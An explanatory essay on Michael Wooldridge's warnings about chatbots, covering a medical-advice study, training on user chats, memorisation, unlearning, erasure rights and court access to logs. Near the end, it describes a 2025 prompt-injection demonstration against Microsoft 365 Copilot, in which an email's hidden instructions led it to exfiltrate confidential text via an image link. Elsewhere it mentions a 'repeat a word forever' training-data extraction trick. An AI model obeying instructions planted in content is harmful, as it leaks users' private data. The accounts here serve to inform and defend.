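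The researchers randomly assigned people to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally used at home, which was mostly search engines and trusted sites such as the NHS website. Each group supplied 600 responses. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
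| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming one. Participants who used the models identified the right level of care in fewer than 44.2% of cases, which was not a statistically significant difference from the control group.

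Information was lost in both directions between people and the models. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important details. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, and people were barely better than chance at picking the correct ones. Two people described very similar symptoms of a bleed on the brain, but one was correctly advised to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

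This is good evidence that the chatbots of 2024 didn't help people judge their symptoms, but weaker evidence that people trusted them too much. A few participants seem to have trusted the chatbot because of how it sounded, including one who wrote that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Many others didn't follow correct suggestions, which is the opposite problem. The participants were also adults imagining an illness, so the study can't show what a frightened teenager would do, or whether anyone would die.

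Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and none of the three models they tested was a reasoning model. Newer models would probably do better alone, but it is less certain that their users would do better, because a model's scores on medical exam questions barely predicted how well people did with it. Simulated patients, played by another language model, named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did.

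Wooldridge expected OpenAI to decline medical questions, but in January 2026 it launched a dedicated health product, ChatGPT Health. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which ChatGPT Health recommended too little care for 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much for 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. The size of that failure is in dispute, as *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) attributes part of it to how researchers pose the questions. Many people consult AI when deciding whether to seek care. In a 2026 survey by the health policy organisation KFF, also cited in *CARE-Bench*, 41% of those who used AI for health information said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

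### His remedies

Wooldridge's main advice is to check the facts. His Oxford colleagues Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *Large Language Models pose risk to science with false answers*, suggested making this easier by having the user supply the facts and ask the model only to transform them, for example by turning bullet points into a conclusion. The user can then compare the result with the original. This works well for drafting and summarising, but it doesn't help the teenager, who doesn't have the facts to supply.

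He also suggested to Elsevier that one model could write a text and another criticise it until they agreed. Yilun Du and colleagues had already tested a similar method in 2023 on biographies of computer scientists. When several copies of a model debated their answers, accuracy rose from about 66% to 74%. A 2024 comparison by Andries Smit and colleagues found that debate didn't reliably beat simpler methods, such as asking a model several times and taking the most common answer.

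Either method should catch some errors better than others. Inconsistent answers, such as the three different birthdays DeepSeek gave for Kalai, are a useful warning. But models trained on similar text will tend to make the same stereotyped guess, so two of them might both produce the false claim that Wooldridge went to Cambridge.

He also believes AI should never pose as a person. In BBC Science Focus' *Would you swear at ChatGPT if it had a head?*, an interview before the 2023 Christmas Lectures, he said "it should always be presented as a tool". Mittelstadt and colleagues likewise blame misplaced trust partly on the design of chatbots as helpful, human-sounding agents. Labels affect people's judgement. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* describes research in which people rated AI-written advice highly until they learned where it came from.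 However, a label lowers trust in both good and bad advice, and people still have to tell them apart.

Independent testing could take some of that burden off users. *Language-Models-as-a-Service* (La Malfa, Petrov and colleagues, 2023), which Wooldridge co-wrote, explains why such testing is difficult when companies offer models only as online services. Outsiders can't inspect the models or their training data, and companies may replace the models with little notice. Researchers who type test questions into a chatbot may also be giving them to the company as training data, which spoils the test. Every company in the paper's survey disclaimed any warranty that its models' answers were accurate.

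The paper proposed that companies keep old versions available for longer and rerun registered tests at every update. The problem it described still occurs. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users in February 2026, days after Bean and colleagues published their results on it.

### The Hindenburg warning

By 2026 Wooldridge was also worried that people would stop trusting AI altogether. He compared the danger to the Hindenburg, the German airship that burned in New Jersey in 1937, killing 36 people and destroying public confidence in airships. RNZ's *Oxford professor's AI disaster warning* (2026) gives his examples of a lethal software update for self-driving vehicles and an AI-driven breach of airline systems. He predicted that such a disaster would happen because companies are rushing products to market.

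A disaster is easy to imagine, but it might not end public interest in AI. Airships already faced competition from aeroplanes. Aeroplanes also crashed many times, but people kept using them because they were useful and had no good substitute. AI is also used in thousands of products, and a fatal error in a car might do little to put people off chatbots.

The harms in his medical example would be much harder to see than a burning airship. A teenager who stays at home because of a chatbot's bad advice may never be counted in any statistics about AI, and the next person with the same symptoms would have no reason to trust the chatbot less.

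## The advice not to tell ChatGPT anything private

Wooldridge gave his best-known privacy warning in a Daily Mail interview just before the BBC broadcast his 2023 Christmas Lectures. The news agency PA reported it, and other outlets ran its text, including the Irish Examiner under the title *Chatbot users should not share private information with software, expert warns*. The Guardian's *AI expert warns against telling your secrets to chatbots such as ChatGPT* (2023) followed on 26 December, and the Indian broadcaster NDTV drew on The Guardian for its own report.

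Wooldridge said it was "extremely unwise" to complain about personal relationships or express political views to a chatbot. He told users to assume that whatever they type will be "fed directly into future versions" of the chatbot, and said they would have almost no chance of getting it back. He also said that a chatbot has no empathy, which is a reason not to expect comfort from it but has little to do with privacy.

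OpenAI gave users similar advice before Wooldridge did. Its page of common questions, *What is ChatGPT?*, tells them, "Please don't share any sensitive information in your conversations." An extract on the website beSpacific shows that the page included this line in March 2023.

That month the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a more careful version of the warning, *ChatGPT and large language models*, by David C and Paul J. It explained that a model doesn't automatically learn from what people type into it, but the company running it stores their queries and would "almost certainly" use them in development at some point. It advised people not to put sensitive information into public chatbots or ask anything that would cause trouble if it became public. A question can be revealing because of who asks it, as when a chief executive asks how best to lay off an employee.

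### Do chats become training data?

When Wooldridge spoke, OpenAI could train its models on ordinary users' chats unless they had opted out. OpenAI introduced the first switch for opting out on 25 April 2023, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Will Let Users Decide Whether AI Will Train on Their Data* (2023). The switch turned off chat history and kept new conversations out of training, and OpenAI promised in *New ways to manage your data in ChatGPT* to delete those conversations after 30 days. Users who wanted to opt out and keep their history had to find a separate request form. In April 2024, OpenAI added a simple setting that let users do both, according to BGR's *ChatGPT Got A Big Privacy Upgrade*.

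OpenAI gave business customers better terms. By default, it did not train its models on data sent through its API, the service that connects other companies' software to those models, and it promised the same for a planned business subscription.

Wooldridge's "you should assume" was good advice, but conversations were not all "fed directly into future versions" of ChatGPT. OpenAI did not train on conversations from users who had opted out, and it selected and filtered other users' conversations before training on them. Users can't see which conversations a company selects, so it is safest to assume that it might select any of them.

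The rules for personal accounts in late 2026 are similar. The table below draws on OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Meta's column relies mainly on *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study of policies from 2025.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini | Meta AI |
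|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the company train on chats? | Yes, unless the user opts out | If the user allows it | Yes, while the "Keep activity" setting is on | Yes |
| Can the user opt out? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No clear route |
| What may it use despite an opt-out? | Conversations the user has rated | Rated conversations and those flagged for safety | Feedback and up to 24 hours of chats | Not applicable |
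| How long does it keep chats? | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days, with exceptions | Up to five years if used for training | 18 months by default, or up to three years if a person has reviewed them | As long as Meta says it needs them |

Users who opt out of training can easily miss the exception for ratings. If one of them clicks "thumbs down" on one answer about her divorce, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation.

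King and colleagues read 28 documents from six American companies and concluded that all six appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. The evidence for Amazon was thin, since there was nothing about AI training in its privacy policy and the researchers relied on a notice in the chatbot itself. Anthropic required users to opt in until it changed its policy in August 2025. The new policy's wording, "if you choose to allow us", sounds like an opt-in, but the researchers class it as an opt-out because training is the default.

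OpenAI now promises less about removing personal details. Its *User Content Opt Out Request* (2023) said, "We remove any personally identifiable information" from data intended for improving models. Its *How your data is used to improve model performance* now says only that the company takes steps to "reduce the amount" of such information. The newer wording is more believable, because software can delete a phone number but can't easily recognise every story that identifies someone.

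### Following one sentence

Suppose a woman types "My sister Ruth has left her husband and is staying at 14 Mill Lane" into ChatGPT, with training switched on. ChatGPT saves the sentence in a chat log under her account, where she can delete it. OpenAI says it removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, unless it has already de-identified them and separated them from the account, or must keep them for security or legal reasons.

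If OpenAI selects the conversation for training, it puts a copy in a training set. That is still a collection of files, so an engineer could find the sentence and delete it. Companies often remove the user's identity at this stage. *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, for example, says Anthropic unlinks chats from user IDs before using them. This protects the woman but makes her sentence harder to find if she later wants it deleted. Ruth's name and address stay in the text unless a filter removes them.

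Training then uses the sentence, along with a vast amount of other text, to adjust the model's parameters very slightly. Deleting the training file afterwards doesn't change those parameters. The company couldn't simply subtract the sentence's effect either, because every later adjustment started from parameters that the sentence had helped to set.

A model with a single parameter illustrates the problem. Suppose the parameter starts at 0, and each piece of text moves it halfway towards a target. Ruth's sentence has a target of 10, so it moves the parameter to 5. The next text has a target of 4, so it moves the parameter to 4.5. Subtracting the 5 that Ruth's sentence added gives −0.5, but training without her sentence would have given 2. The sure way to get the right value is to train the model again without her sentence.

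Opting out doesn't change finished models either. *Does Anthropic train on your data* explains that switching training off for Claude affects future training, but not a run that has already started or a model already released. The sentence's influence can disappear when the company retires the model, if it trains the replacement without that text.

Wooldridge told Lab News that there is no obvious database in which one can point to "where information about Mike is stored". A database keeps facts about Mike in a record that someone can correct or erase, but the parameters that help a neural network produce an answer about Mike also help it produce answers about football. He was right that retrieving data from a trained model is nearly impossible, but he left the chat log out of his warning, and deletion usually works there.

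### What models memorise

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* says that models do not "store or retain copies" of their training data. Models can still reproduce some passages word for word, which researchers call memorisation. In February 2023, Gal reported in *ChatGPT is a data privacy nightmare* that ChatGPT had given him the opening passages of the novel *Catch-22*.

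A month before Wooldridge's interview, Milad Nasr and colleagues showed that ChatGPT had memorised private details too. They asked it to repeat a word such as "poem" forever, and after many repetitions it sometimes began to print training data instead. They collected more than 10,000 distinct passages for about $200, and some contained people's contact details. OpenAI blocked that particular trick.

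In 2022 Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found that language models produced a passage that appeared ten times in their training data about a thousand times as often as one that appeared once. Ruth's address might appear in only one conversation, so a model is much less likely to reproduce it than a passage from *Catch-22*, which is all over the web. The same weakness with rare facts that leads the model to invent birthdays gives her some protection. The protection isn't complete, because Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had already extracted from GPT-2 personal details that appeared in just one training document.

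The danger may be greater when a company trains a model on its own records. In NYU's *ChatGPT may share user inputs, security experts say*, Justin Cappos warned that sensitive material used to build a helpdesk tool can be "leaked back out".

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove learned data from a model without retraining the whole model. One reliable approach divides the training data among several smaller models, so that only one needs retraining after a deletion, but this can reduce quality. Other methods use less computation by training an existing model to stop giving the unwanted answers, but they may only hide the knowledge. In 2024 Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested several of these methods and found that models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge meant to be removed. The figure rose to 83% when the researchers stored the models' parameters less precisely, a routine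 way to save memory.

### The right to erasure and correction

The GDPR, the European data-protection law, gives people the right to have their personal data erased or corrected and to object to its use. The UK has kept a version of it. These rights are easy to apply to a chat log but hard to apply to a model.

In 2024 the privacy group noyb complained to the Austrian regulator that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure. OpenAI said it could block the answer but couldn't correct it. The false claim that Wooldridge studied at Cambridge poses the same difficulty, because there may be no false document about him to delete.

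Regulators have disagreed about whether language models contain personal data. Hamburg's data-protection authority argued in July 2024 that they don't store any. That December the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said it depends on the model, particularly on how likely it is that someone could extract personal data from it. Nasr's results make it hard to defend the claim that no language model contains personal data.

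OpenAI accepts objections but says some rights "may not be absolute". It relies on "legitimate interests", a legal basis that lets a company process personal data without consent if people's rights don't outweigh its reasons. Its usual remedies, such as blocking an answer, can stop ChatGPT from repeating a fact about Ruth without removing the fact from the model.

### The strategy that reached competitors

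Wooldridge told Lab News about an "infamous example" in which employees used a language model to write a company strategy, and the same strategy was available to competitors a few days later. He didn't name the company, and no documented case matches the story.

The story is unlikely because in 2023 a new version of a model typically took months to prepare, and ChatGPT didn't learn from one user's prompt in time to answer another's a few days later. The story resembles a scenario that the security company Cyberhaven published in February 2023, in which an executive pastes a strategy document into ChatGPT and an outsider later asks it about the firm's priorities. Cyberhaven presented the outsider's success as a possibility, but Wooldridge may have heard a version in which it had already happened.

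In the best-known real case, Korean media reported in March 2023 that staff in Samsung's semiconductor division had pasted confidential material into ChatGPT three times in about three weeks. Two of the incidents involved source code, and the third involved a recording of a meeting that an employee wanted turned into minutes. Samsung restricted such tools soon afterwards, and Tech.co's *7 Things You Should Never Share with ChatGPT* lists Apple among the companies that did the same.

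Samsung lost control of the material as soon as it reached OpenAI's servers. But SlashGear's *14 Things You Should Never Ask ChatGPT* notes it isn't clear whether the leak harmed the company, and there is no public evidence that a competitor got the code from ChatGPT.

### Exposure without any training

A stored chat can reach other people even if no model is ever trained on it. On 20 March 2023, six days after the NCSC warned that companies might accidentally make queries public, a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations.

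Staff and contractors can read chats too. OpenAI lets authorised people read them to investigate abuse, give support, handle legal matters or improve its models, and the opt-out removes only the last of these reasons. Google separates chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, and keeps reviewed chats for up to three years even if the user deletes the originals. Separating a chat from its account doesn't always hide who wrote it. King and colleagues cite an investigation in which contractors for Meta said they routinely saw identifying details, and the reporters identified at least one person.

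Users are now challenging these practices in court. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action that accuses OpenAI of misleading people about such reviews. In another case, reported in MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026), the company argued that the plaintiff had agreed to terms under which it might disclose prompts to third parties. That argument may succeed in court, but *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that LLM privacy policies have grown longer, remain vague and require college-level reading ability.

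Courts can override a company's deletion rules. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and others, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats users had asked it to delete. The order exempted ChatGPT Enterprise, and OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended that September. The court later made OpenAI give the plaintiffs 20 million de-identified conversations.

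Other courts have sought the chats of particular people. *Your AI chats could be used in court* (Bradbury, 2026) reports that The Washington Post found 12 legal cases that used chat histories. *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (The News International, 2026) reports that in December 2026 a US federal judge ordered the release, with most redactions removed, of ChatGPT records linked to the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Few people would object to an inquiry into a killing, but lawyers can also seek chats in a divorce or a dispute with an employer. A conversation with a doctor or solicitor usually has legal protection that a similar conversation with a chatbot lacks.

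Some users have published their own chats without realising it. ChatGPT lets people share a conversation through a link, and in 2025 it also offered a checkbox that let search engines find the shared page. Many users seem not to have understood what ticking it meant. OpenAI removed the option that summer after conversations turned up in Google searches.

Some companies also use chats for advertising. Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose the posts and advertisements they see. According to Fortune (2025), the only way to avoid this is not to use Meta AI. Google says it doesn't use Gemini chats to show ads, and Claude has no ads. OpenAI shows ads in ChatGPT but says it doesn't share conversations with advertisers. A chat could still influence which ads a user sees, and OpenAI offers separate controls for ad personalisation.

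### Agents with access to accounts

Wooldridge warned people about what they type into ChatGPT. By 2026 chatbots could also act as agents, carrying out tasks through a user's email, files and other accounts. Someone who connects a mailbox gives the agent access to years of messages, including other people's private information, without typing any of it.

Anthropic doesn't train on raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, unless someone copies it into the conversation. But training is only part of the risk, because an agent can also send information to the wrong place. Google warns that Gemini may make purchases or share data with third parties "unexpectedly", and tells users to supervise its web browsing closely. OpenAI's *Privacy and policies* lists "Elevated Risk" labels for connected apps and web access.

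An attacker can also cause such a leak deliberately. A language model receives its user's instructions and the contents of an email as one stream of tokens, so it may follow a command that a stranger has put in the email. In 2025 the security company Aim Security demonstrated this on Microsoft 365 Copilot. The attacker sent an email with hidden instructions, and when the user later asked Copilot a related question, it retrieved the email along with the user's files. The instructions made Copilot put confidential text into the web address of an image. When the user's software tried to load the image, it sent the text to the attacker's server. Opting out of training would not have prevented this. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that it had affected no customers.

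### When it makes sense to share

There are good reasons to tell a chatbot something personal, because advice depends on context. In the Oxford study of medical chatbots by Bean and colleagues, people often left out details that the model needed. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has been able to use a user's past conversations to tailor its replies, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*. A person with a complicated illness may reasonably value tailored replies more than avoiding the small chance of a leak.

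Users can also reduce the risk by turning training off, deleting old chats and using ChatGPT's temporary chats, which stay out of the history and out of training, though OpenAI may keep them for up to 30 days for safety purposes. These steps deal with most of what Wooldridge warned about in 2023, but they don't make a conversation confidential. However, Jennifer King, who led the Stanford study, answered "Absolutely yes" when Stanford University (2025) asked her whether users should worry.

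Wooldridge's rule is too broad for everyday use. Telling ChatGPT one's views on income tax carries little risk for most people in Britain, and asking about a rash may do some good. The NCSC's test is whether a question would cause trouble if it became public. This is more useful because it covers exposure through a court order or a careless contractor as well as through training. The answer also depends on the person, since a political opinion that is harmless for one person in Oxford could be dangerous for another who has family in an authoritarian state.

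Leaving out names helps, but it protects other people more than the user. The woman could have kept Ruth's name and address from OpenAI by asking how to support a sister who has left her husband, but the woman's own ChatGPT account would still have identified her.
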